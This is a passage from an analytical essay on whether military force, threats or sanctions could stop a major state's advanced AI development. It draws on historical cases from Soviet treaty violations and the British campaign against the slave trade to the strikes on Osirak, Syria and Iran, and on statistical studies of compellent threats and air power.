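The United States also had to decide what to do when the Soviet Union broke agreements. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

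The Reagan administration called the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1984, and later said it would sign no new strategic weapons treaty while the radar stood. The Soviet government stopped construction in 1987, after letting members of Congress visit, and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. The next month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it had been an open violation. Mikhail Gorbachev's predecessors had kept building despite the same accusation. American pressure helped because Gorbachev wanted arms cuts and better relations with the West, and valued both much more than an unfinished radar.

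The Soviet biological weapons programme was far more serious. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Washington suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed any complaint to the Security Council.

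Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments pressed Gorbachev in private, partly because a public scandal might have weakened him, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the United States has since accused it of keeping an offensive programme.

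### Would force have failed, or was it unnecessary?

Governments may have held back because force would have failed, or because they never needed it, having found they could live with what they had feared. For the Soviet Union, the records better support the first explanation. Nitze's group rejected war in 1950 because they expected an attack to fail and thought it wrong. They are unlikely to have thought the danger tolerable, since they expected that a growing Soviet arsenal could create a disastrous situation by 1954.

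For China in 1964, both explanations have some support. Robert Johnson expected an attack to delay the programme without ending it, and he also expected a Chinese bomb to change little. Each estimate lowered the expected gain from a strike, so either alone might have been enough to dissuade the president from attacking. Robert Johnson's confidence that the United States could live with the bomb also depended on deterrence, which would not help against an AI accident.

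Nobody seriously tested Russell's idea that a threat alone might work. Officers and diplomats estimated that force would fail, but some of them wanted bigger budgets or quieter relations, and no war showed whether they were right. Iraq, Syria and Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the Israeli and American attacks on their nuclear sites can't show whether force would have worked against the Soviet Union or China.

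The evidence that restraint was tolerable is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from a single course of history in which the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully. If the crisis had led to nuclear war, survivors would have judged the decision in the 1940s not to attack the Soviet programme very differently. An American attack on the Chinese programme in 1964 might have left China without a bomb when Soviet troops massed on its border in 1969. China might then have settled sooner, or the Soviet Union might have been more willing to invade.

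## Force against weaker states, from slave ships to Iran

Governments have used force more readily against countries less able to retaliate than the Soviet Union or China. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the clearest case of force against free riders. Britain banned its own subjects from the trade in 1807, then spent sixty years trying to make other countries give it up.

### Britain and the slave trade

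Before Britain banned the slave trade, its ships carried about half the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves, and its colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes how rivals gained when Britain acted alone. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. French, Spanish and American traders took over the African markets British merchants left. Slave ships still carried an average of 525,000 people a decade between 1811 and 1850.

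About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and it cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year. Most of that cost came from Britain's own restraint, which reduced its trade and made sugar more expensive. The patrols, courts and diplomacy aimed at other countries cost only 0.05 per cent of national income a year, so one rich state could afford the enforcement alone.

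Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's willingness to keep paying for the patrols to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England saw slavery as a national sin, and the two main parties were so evenly matched that each needed their votes. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, which found that support for the patrols came mainly from principled opposition to the slave trade. That support was not always secure. In 1850 the House of Commons voted by 232 to 154 to continue the patrols, after the prime minister and foreign secretary had threatened to resign.

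Legal limits were harder for Britain to overcome than the cost. In 1817 a British court ruled that in peacetime the navy could not search foreign merchant ships without their government's consent. Britain therefore had to negotiate a treaty with each maritime country, and as long as one had not signed, slave traders from any other country could escape search by flying its flag.

Portugal let Britain search its ships only north of the equator, which left much of the traffic to Brazil untouched. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships, including ships that carried slaving equipment but no slaves. The Duke of Wellington warned that this could provoke a general war, but Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842. When Britain's treaty right to search Brazilian ships expired in 1845, Parliament passed a similar act against Brazil. The act relied on a clause in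 an 1826 treaty that treated slave trading as piracy. According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), the government's lawyers later lost confidence in that argument.

The slave trade to Brazil still grew. In 1846 Britain stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than its own, so British shoppers bought more slave-grown sugar and helped pay for the voyages the navy was trying to prevent.

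In June 1850 British warships began operating inside Brazilian ports, where they burned slave ships and exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. On 11 July the emperor and his Council of State concluded that a long conflict would paralyse commerce, might encourage slaves to revolt, and would leave Brazil exposed in a war it expected with Argentina. Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade in September and enforced it, and by 1853 the slave trade had almost ended.

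#### Who ended the Brazilian trade?

Historians disagree about whether British pressure or Brazil's own choices led it to abolish the slave trade in 1850. *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* attributes the new law and its enforcement largely to British naval action. Needell (2002), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, notes that other historians have pointed to slaveholders' fears of insurrection and yellow fever.

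Brazil had already banned slave imports in 1831, but at least 750,000 people arrived illegally during the 1830s and 1840s. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that the government of the 1830s was too weak to enforce the ban, whereas the government of 1850 controlled the country and had close ties to the planters who would have to accept the loss. *Queirós Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the 1850 act, says that nobody could have suppressed the trade without the Brazilian authorities.

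The speed of the reversal suggests that the warships determined its timing. But British sailors could not police Brazil's coast and plantations, so this was coercion in Schelling's sense, and it worked because Brazil was able to comply. The demand was also limited, since Brazil could keep slavery, as it did until 1888, and planters who needed more labour could buy slaves from elsewhere in the country.

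Britain treated stronger countries differently. France agreed in 1831 to let each navy search the other's merchant ships, but French public anger over the seizures forced Britain to suspend the arrangement in 1845. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848, after a revolution at home. In 1841 Britain claimed the right to check whether ships flying the American flag were entitled to it, then backed down when the United States objected. In 1858 it stopped searching for slavers in Cuban waters because it feared that the United States might respond by seizing Cuba. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, when it was at war with the slave states that had left the Union.

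Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 per cent of the slave trade, and that French and American decisions accounted for the rest. Britain had the world's strongest navy throughout, yet it coerced only countries that could not fight back effectively. *The aftermath of abolition* (2010) records that even the dispute with Brazil soured relations for many years.

### Osirak, 1981

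Attacks on nuclear programmes have usually been attempts at brute force. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq, shortly before it was due to start running. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The Security Council unanimously condemned it, and Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but it may have strengthened Iraq's wish for a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar then led an effort to enrich uranium. Enrichment was slower and harder than using plutonium from a reactor, but Iraq could build much of the equipment itself and hide it in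 ordinary-looking buildings. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons.

Dan Reiter had reached a similar conclusion in a 2005 article on preventive attacks against nuclear programmes. He argued that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, would probably have noticed an attempt to use it that way. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the raid. His later claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable, so these figures call for some caution.

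Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked the Israeli air force commander who had planned the raid for making his job easier. The raid's defenders also doubt that inspectors could have restrained Saddam for long once he had a working reactor and French goodwill.

Both sides could be partly right, since a country can want a bomb more and also find it harder to build. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about Iraqi decisions is better than anything available in 1981, but nobody can observe what Saddam would have done with the reactor. The effect on what outsiders knew is easier to judge. The most worrying part of Iraq's programme before 1981 was a French-built reactor that foreigners visited, but by 1990 it was a network of sites that most foreign governments did not know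 existed.

### Iraq under inspection and bombing, 1991–1998

In the 1991 Gulf War, six weeks of bombing by the world's most capable air forces missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme because the planners did not know where it was. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, found that American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began. Inspectors later found more than twenty.

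Inspectors on the ground finished disarming Iraq. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sanctions would stay until it did. The inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and dismantled the nuclear programme. Iraq constantly obstructed them. In September 1991, Iraqi guards held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents on the nuclear bomb project.

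Force or the threat of it sometimes got inspectors the access they wanted. In January 1993 Iraq barred their aircraft, the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraqi targets, and the flights resumed. In February 1998, with American forces gathering in the Gulf, Saddam agreed to let inspectors into his palaces. These were small demands that Iraq could meet in a day. The demand that it prove it had no banned weapons left was much harder to meet, because Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret in 1991 and kept no reliable records.

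Iraq ended most of its cooperation with weapons inspectors during 1998. The inspectors left in December, and American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. Inspectors did not return until November 2002. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The 1998 bombing therefore hit a country that had already largely disarmed, and the four years without inspections made this harder to discover. The bombing was not the only reason for that gap, because inspections were already failing when it began.

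### Syria, 2007

Israel's raid on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is the best case for a single strike. The reactor, built with North Korean help in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, was close to completion. Israel attacked it alone after President George W. Bush turned down a request that the United States destroy it. Bush refused partly because American intelligence agencies could not find the other facilities that a weapons programme would need.

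Syria cleared the site within weeks, and there is no good evidence that it ever rebuilt the reactor. It denied having one, and Israel did not admit the raid until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could let the attack pass without appearing to back down. Syria also lacked the expertise to build a replacement without foreign help. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, but its inspectors had visited the site only once, in 2008, after Syria had removed the ruins.

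Syria's nuclear program depended on one building and one supplier, and the attacker knew about the building in time, while Iran had several sites, its own engineers and years of warning.

### Sabotage in Iran

The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme began with covert attacks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz plant. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010. Iran replaced the machines, and its output of enriched uranium continued to rise. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

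In 2015 Iran agreed through negotiation to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. It sent almost all its enriched uranium abroad and let inspectors monitor its centrifuges and their parts. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and inspectors lost track of the centrifuges.

Sabotage resumed, and Iran's responses made the programme more dangerous and harder to monitor. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's most prominent nuclear weapons scientist, was killed in November 2020, and within days the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment and less access for inspectors. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. Iran may have wanted to do this anyway to strengthen its position in talks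 with the United States, but the attacks at least gave it an occasion to do so.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants inspectors knew were operating, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a nuclear weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, though it considered the amount and purity of the uranium a serious concern. Iranian officials put Iran's dead at more than 1,000, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

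When the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in March 2026 that "a bit more than 200 kg" probably remained in tunnels at Isfahan, with some more at Natanz. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports a higher estimate for Isfahan from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The institute estimated that Isfahan might hold between 265 and 287 kilograms, which exceeds Grossi's figure by roughly enough for a bomb, and that another site, Fordow, might hold as much as 80 kilograms.

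Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before Israel attacked. It agreed to let inspectors see the plant, then cancelled the visit when the bombing started. Diplomats say the plant is in tunnels that the bombing left largely intact. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, which its inspectors have still never entered, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

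### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders, as ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports. The government survived under Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Ali Khamenei had said publicly for years that Islam forbade nuclear weapons, and outsiders do not know whether his successor feels bound by that.

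The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but the June agreement soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 11 July Trump declared the ceasefire over. American forces have since blockaded Iranian ports while Iran attacks ships that use the strait without its permission.

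By 4 December neither side had conceded. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that Iran's top security official said the strait would remain closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. Trump said he no longer needed a deal because the blockade was enough, though he also thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense". The blockade had turned back at least 163 ships.

The death toll is uncertain. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports at least 8,000 deaths but gives no source. The fighting has also reached countries that did not start it. In June, Iranian drones badly damaged a passenger terminal at Kuwait's main airport, killing one person and wounding dozens. Iran-backed Houthi forces in Yemen have repeatedly attacked Saudi oil and transport facilities.

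The war has done economic damage both outside and inside Iran. In early December oil still cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. At least 19 ships came under attack in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, according to the shipping analysts Kpler. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, citing estimates by the consultancy Rystad Energy, reports that oil flows from the region almost recovered in October but fell by about 20 per cent in the first half of November. Iran has lost far more relative to its size. US Central Command claimed in November that the blockade had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. The Iranian currency fell to a record low of more than 3 million rials to the dollar. These losses have not yet made Iran reopen the strait or readmit inspectors.

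Washington has also been vague about what Iran would have to do. In October Vice President JD Vance said Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its capacity to enrich uranium. Iran has no known enrichment at present, so it is unclear what a reduction would involve or how Iran could prove it had made one.

### Enrichment stopped, and inspectors lost sight of the programme

The strikes appear to have stopped Iran from enriching uranium, but they seem much less successful at making it possible to rule out an Iranian bomb.

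| | Before June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants known to be operating | 3 | None |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg, by the IAEA's estimate | Amount and location unverified |
| Inspectors' access | All declared nuclear sites | The Bushehr power station only |
| Number and location of centrifuges | Unknown | Unknown |

Even Israel does not allege that Iran is enriching uranium now. In October Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facilities, according to NDTV. Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, had given Congress much the same assessment in written testimony. If they are right, bombing has stopped enrichment for well over a year, while earlier sabotage only interrupted it.

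Grossi also told the council that he could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. The agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not been able to track Iran's since June 2025. The Associated Press article *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (June 2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency said it could not tell whether Iran had suspended all its enrichment work.

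The evidence that Iran has not rebuilt is strongest for large construction at sites already monitored by satellite, but even that evidence needs interpretation. A January 2026 photograph published with the original version of the same account of the enrichment programme (Murphy, 2026) shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. The roof could hide repairs or shelter people salvaging equipment. A small hidden plant would be much harder to spot, and Iran might not need a large one. Most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent, so relatively few centrifuges could bring the surviving uranium to weapons grade.

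The strikes have therefore done more to end industrial enrichment than to rule out a bomb. They have probably made a bomb harder to build, because Iran has lost plants, equipment and experts, and its enemies are watching closely. They may also have made Iran's leaders more eager to have one, as happened in Iraq, but there is no good evidence yet of what the new leadership has decided.

The loss of inspection also makes it harder to stop fighting. Trump justified the February attack as necessary to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, eight months after strikes that he said had destroyed its nuclear facilities. His secretary of state gave other reasons, including Iran's missiles, so suspicion about its nuclear program was not the only cause. But without inspectors, Iran has no convincing way to show that it is not building a weapon, and its enemies can always find grounds for another attack.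 Debs and Monteiro describe a similar danger, in which a state strikes because it can't see what its rival is doing.

Diplomatic pressure has not restored access. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). A few days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). The IAEA wants access so that it can calm fears of a bomb, but those fears help justify the attacks that Iran says must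 end first.

### How far the cases apply to a major industrial state

The successes depended on weaknesses that a major industrial state does not have. Brazil had no navy that could threaten Britain, and Syria could not replace its reactor. Britain could keep patrols off Africa for fifty years, and the United States can blockade Iranian ports, because their opponents could not drive their ships away. No coalition could count on sustaining patrols or a blockade off the coast of China or the United States. Secrecy also helped in Syria, but a government could hardly deny that a foreign air force had bombed its leading AI laboratories.

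Iran's resistance suggests that force would work even less well against a nuclear power. But Iran's leaders believe that their enemies want to overthrow them, and a large, secure state might find a narrow demand about AI easier to accept. Brazil gave in to Britain over the slave trade partly because Britain left Brazil's government and slavery itself in place.

Any lasting halt would also depend on cooperation from the major power's own officials, just as ending the slave trade to Brazil depended on the Brazilian police and ending Iraq's weapons programs after 1991 depended on Iraqi records and witnesses. Strikes would make that cooperation less likely, at least at first.

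Destroying a plant may not destroy what it has already produced. Iran stored its enriched uranium in small containers, and much of it probably survived the destruction of the buildings where it was enriched. A trained AI model would be even easier to save. The IAEA last counted 440.9 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium, but an attacker would have no equivalent count of AI models, because no international body keeps a record of the most capable models and who holds copies.

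Advanced AI chips are harder to replace than the enrichment equipment that Iraq and Iran could largely make at home. But if a country depends on foreign suppliers for its chips, other states can slow it down without bombing, by refusing to sell to it.

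## Statistical studies of threats and air strikes

Historians write most about dramatic cases, which may not be typical. Political scientists have therefore tried to list every threat or air campaign of a given kind, count how many worked, and look for what the successes had in common.

### Sechser's list of 210 threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another state change something and threatened to attack if it refused. The demand had to be explicit and concern something the target was already doing or already held. The list omits China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea because American troops had not yet crossed the border. It also excludes threats between states already at war with each other.

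A threat counts as a success if the target voluntarily does most of what the challenger asked. By that standard, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded, or 41.4 per cent. The American ultimatum to Iraq in 1990 counts as a failure because Saddam Hussein never agreed to leave Kuwait, even though a coalition army later drove Iraq out. A threat can still count as a success if the target gives in after some fighting. *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book that Sechser wrote with Matthew Fuhrmann, uses the same list but counts only threats that worked without any force, which lowers the success rate to about 30 per cent. The lower figure is more relevant to a coalition that hopes to avoid a war.

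Sechser compares his 41 per cent success rate for compellent threats with two earlier studies of threats meant to deter attacks on a third country, which found success rates of 59 and 50 per cent. The gap fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser treats the comparison as tentative. Deterrence successes are also hard to identify, since a state that did not attack may never have meant to.

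Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those that spent less. A weak state probably makes a threat only when it has some unusual advantage, while a strong one can risk failure, so the difference doesn't show that weakness helps. Half of the threats accompanied by troop movements or other shows of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest. The troops may have convinced the target, or governments may have moved them mainly when they already meant to fight. Sechser presents these as simple comparisons that do not control for other differences between the cases.

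### Do nuclear weapons make threats work better?

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence." Unlike an army, a nuclear bomb cannot be used to take a disputed city or free hostages. A government that used one to win a lesser dispute would also suffer enormous diplomatic and political damage, so its target has good reason to doubt the threat.

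In *Standoffs*, nuclear-armed challengers succeed 20 per cent of the time and other challengers 32 per cent. After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and several other factors, the estimated success rates are 29 and 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no nuclear advantage under looser definitions of success that allowed some fighting or partial compliance.

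Kroenig (2013) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He studied 52 pairings of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that such a state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one and hold out longer.

The two studies disagree partly because they address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann examine whether a target obeyed a demand, comparing states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not. Kroenig examines which of two nuclear-armed opponents came out ahead, even if neither had demanded anything. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig counts this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although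 the United States had not asked the Soviets for anything.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, also object to how Kroenig counted. His 52 observations come from only 20 crises, because each confrontation appears once as a win and once as a loss. He also compares arsenals two countries at a time. In the 1961 Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States despite having far fewer nuclear weapons, so the crisis should count against his theory. But he also pairs the Soviet Union with Britain and France, which had smaller arsenals than it did, and those pairings count in the theory's favour. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that the effect of superiority disappears once they credit Britain and France with American protection.

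In the same online exchange, Kroenig (2013) argued that Sechser's list must be faulty because it produces "bizarre" results. In some statistical models based on the list, states appear to be better at coercion if they have weaker armies or no nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that weak states often have strong reasons to resist, and that scholars should judge data by the collection method, not the results.

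Sechser and Fuhrmann have the better data for judging threats, because every case on their list includes a threat. But only ten of the successes, from seven separate crises, involve nuclear-armed challengers, which is too few to rule out a moderate advantage for them. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the results of the wider statistical literature as conflicting. Even if Kroenig is right, winning a crisis is a much smaller achievement than enforcing limits on a rival's laboratories for decades.

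### Threats against major powers

Sechser's list breaks down into 242 challenger-target pairs, and the target was a major power in 36 of them. These include Japanese demands on the Soviet Union in the 1930s and German demands on Britain and France in 1939. Sechser's article doesn't give the number of successes among the 36. "Major power" is also a poor measure of industrial strength. The label comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of wars and military power, which does not treat Germany as a major power between 1918 and 1925, so the Allied threats over reparations count as threats against a minor power.

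*Standoffs* lists the demand and outcome for each of the 51 threats that nuclear-armed states made between 1945 and 2001. Seven of those threats were aimed at major powers.

| Year | Challenger | Target | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | Success |
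| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Withdraw from Zhenbao Island | Failure |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Negotiate over the border | Failure, though China agreed after minor fighting |
| 1970 | United States | Soviet Union | Stop building a submarine base in Cuba | Success |
| 1979 | Soviet Union | China | Withdraw from Vietnam | Failure |

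Four of these seven threats succeeded, compared with six of the 44 against weaker states. But the seven entries come from only five crises, and threats alone may not explain the successes. At Suez, American economic pressure probably mattered more to Britain than the Soviet threat did. In 1962 Khrushchev won concessions from President Kennedy, who publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

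All four successful demands concerned actions the target had recently begun outside its borders. None of the 51 demands required a major power to give up a weapon or technology at home. The only demands about arms inspections went to Iraq, which readmitted inspectors in 1997 but refused under a similar threat in 1998.

In the seven cases, only the Soviet Union, in 1962 and 1970, could clearly both rebuild from its own industry and devastate the state coercing it. But the United States hardly needed Soviet trade, so none of the cases meets the full definition of a major industrial state.

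### What bombing achieves

Pape's *Bombing to Win* counts a campaign as a success only if the target gives in while it could still go on fighting. Two of the targets, Germany and Japan, were major industrial powers already fighting a total war. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians, but Germany did not surrender until Allied armies had overrun it. Japan surrendered before it was invaded. Pape attributes this mainly to the naval blockade and the Soviet attack in Manchuria, which he argues convinced Japanese leaders that they could not defend the home islands. He thinks the burning of Japan's cities, and even the atomic bombs, made much less difference. But the second atomic bomb and the Soviet attack came on the same day, so their effects are very hard to separate.

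Pape's conclusion that denial works better than punishment is hard to apply to AI. In his cases denial usually meant ruining a military plan, for example by cutting off an army's supplies until it could no longer hold territory. A government whose army faces defeat has a reason to settle at once, whereas one that has lost some data centres can wait and build others, perhaps underground, while its armed forces remain intact.

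Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested similar ideas statistically on every attempt they could identify to coerce a country with air power between 1917 and 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their totals of 19 successes and 34 failures, a success rate of 36 per cent. Like Pape, they found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no clear difference. Demands that a government change its leadership were less likely to succeed.

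It is reassuring that the two studies agree, but they draw on many of the same wars. Both are also open to hindsight bias, because a scholar who already knows that a country gave in may judge its army to have been more vulnerable than its leaders thought at the time. Since 1945 very few targets of bombing have been able to bomb the attacker's cities in return, so the 36 per cent figure comes mostly from contests much easier than one with China or the United States.

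### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which covers 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack another country's nuclear facilities, or seriously consider it, when the two countries had already fought each other, when their foreign policies diverged sharply, and when the country building the bomb was a harsh autocracy. In short, governments consider attacking when they badly fear what a particular rival would do with the weapon.

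All three conditions held between the United States and China in the early 1960s, when Kennedy's advisers discussed an attack that never took place. That case also illustrates a weakness of the study, which groups attacks that governments considered with attacks they carried out. The factors that lead a government to consider a strike may differ from those that lead it to carry one out. Declassified American records also make it much easier to find out which attacks the United States considered than which ones the Soviet Union or China considered.

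In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann asked how much past attacks had delayed nuclear programmes. There were too few attacks for much statistical analysis, so they examined the history of each programme. They concluded that attacks had sometimes caused delays, but not reliably. Any such estimate depends on when the country would have built a bomb without the attack, which nobody can observe, so scholars still disagree about the effect of the strike on Osirak.

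Germany and Japan were the only major industrial states whose nuclear work came under attack in the twentieth century, and neither built a bomb. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, which made heavy water for German reactor research. The Germans restarted production within months. American bombers hit the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying most of the remaining heavy water to Germany. But the German army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and had scaled back its support before these attacks. In Japan, a fire raid on Tokyo in April 1945 destroyed uranium-separation equipment that had produced almost nothing.

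The attacks on Vemork probably slowed German reactor research, but they are weak evidence that bombing can stop a determined industrial power. They also took place during a world war, so the attackers did not have to worry about starting a war.

### The threats nobody made

All these success rates cover only threats and attacks that governments chose to make. Governments choose partly by guessing what will work, so the rates can be misleading about the cases they passed over. This selection effect can make coercion look either more or less effective than it is.

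Suppose that in each of 100 disputes a stronger state wants to coerce a weaker one. In 50 of them the weaker state expects a threat and gives way before one is made. In 30 the outcome is uncertain, so the stronger state makes a threat, which works in 12. In the other 20 a threat would certainly fail, so none is made. The recorded success rate is therefore 12 out of 30 threats, or 40 per cent. This understates the stronger states' power, because they got what they wanted in 62 of the 100 disputes, including the 50 in which no threat was needed. But if they had also made threats in the 20 hopeless disputes, only 12 of 50 threats would have worked, or 24 per cent. The success rate of a new threat in one of those 20 disputes would be zero.

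*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* uses quiet yielding to explain part of the dispute over nuclear coercion. In crises between states with arsenals of similar size, the one with more weapons tends to win. This advantage disappears when one arsenal is vastly larger, because the weaker state usually yields before a crisis begins. It refuses only if yielding would also threaten its existence, and a leading AI state might see an order to shut down that way.

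In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear-armed states did badly because they chose harder disputes. They found that only 51 per cent of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues governments usually care about most, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. They also jointly estimated the chances that a state would make a threat and that it would succeed, and still found no nuclear advantage. These checks make the comparison between nuclear and non-nuclear states more convincing, but they cannot show what would have happened if governments had made demands they thought hopeless.

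If a coalition is considering force against a leading AI state, that state has already refused to join and resisted diplomacy, so it is not one of the 50 that give way quietly. It is either an uncertain case or a hopeless one, and hopeless seems more likely for a nuclear-armed country asked to abandon its most important technology. The success rates of 30 to 40 per cent are therefore probably too high for such a threat.

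## Sanctions and export controls against large economies

The worst difficulty of attacking a nuclear-armed country is that it may retaliate with missiles. Economic pressure, such as refusing to sell it chips or buy its oil, is unlikely to provoke that response because no forces cross its border. Governments also have plenty of experience with sanctions. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023, including some against the world's largest economies.

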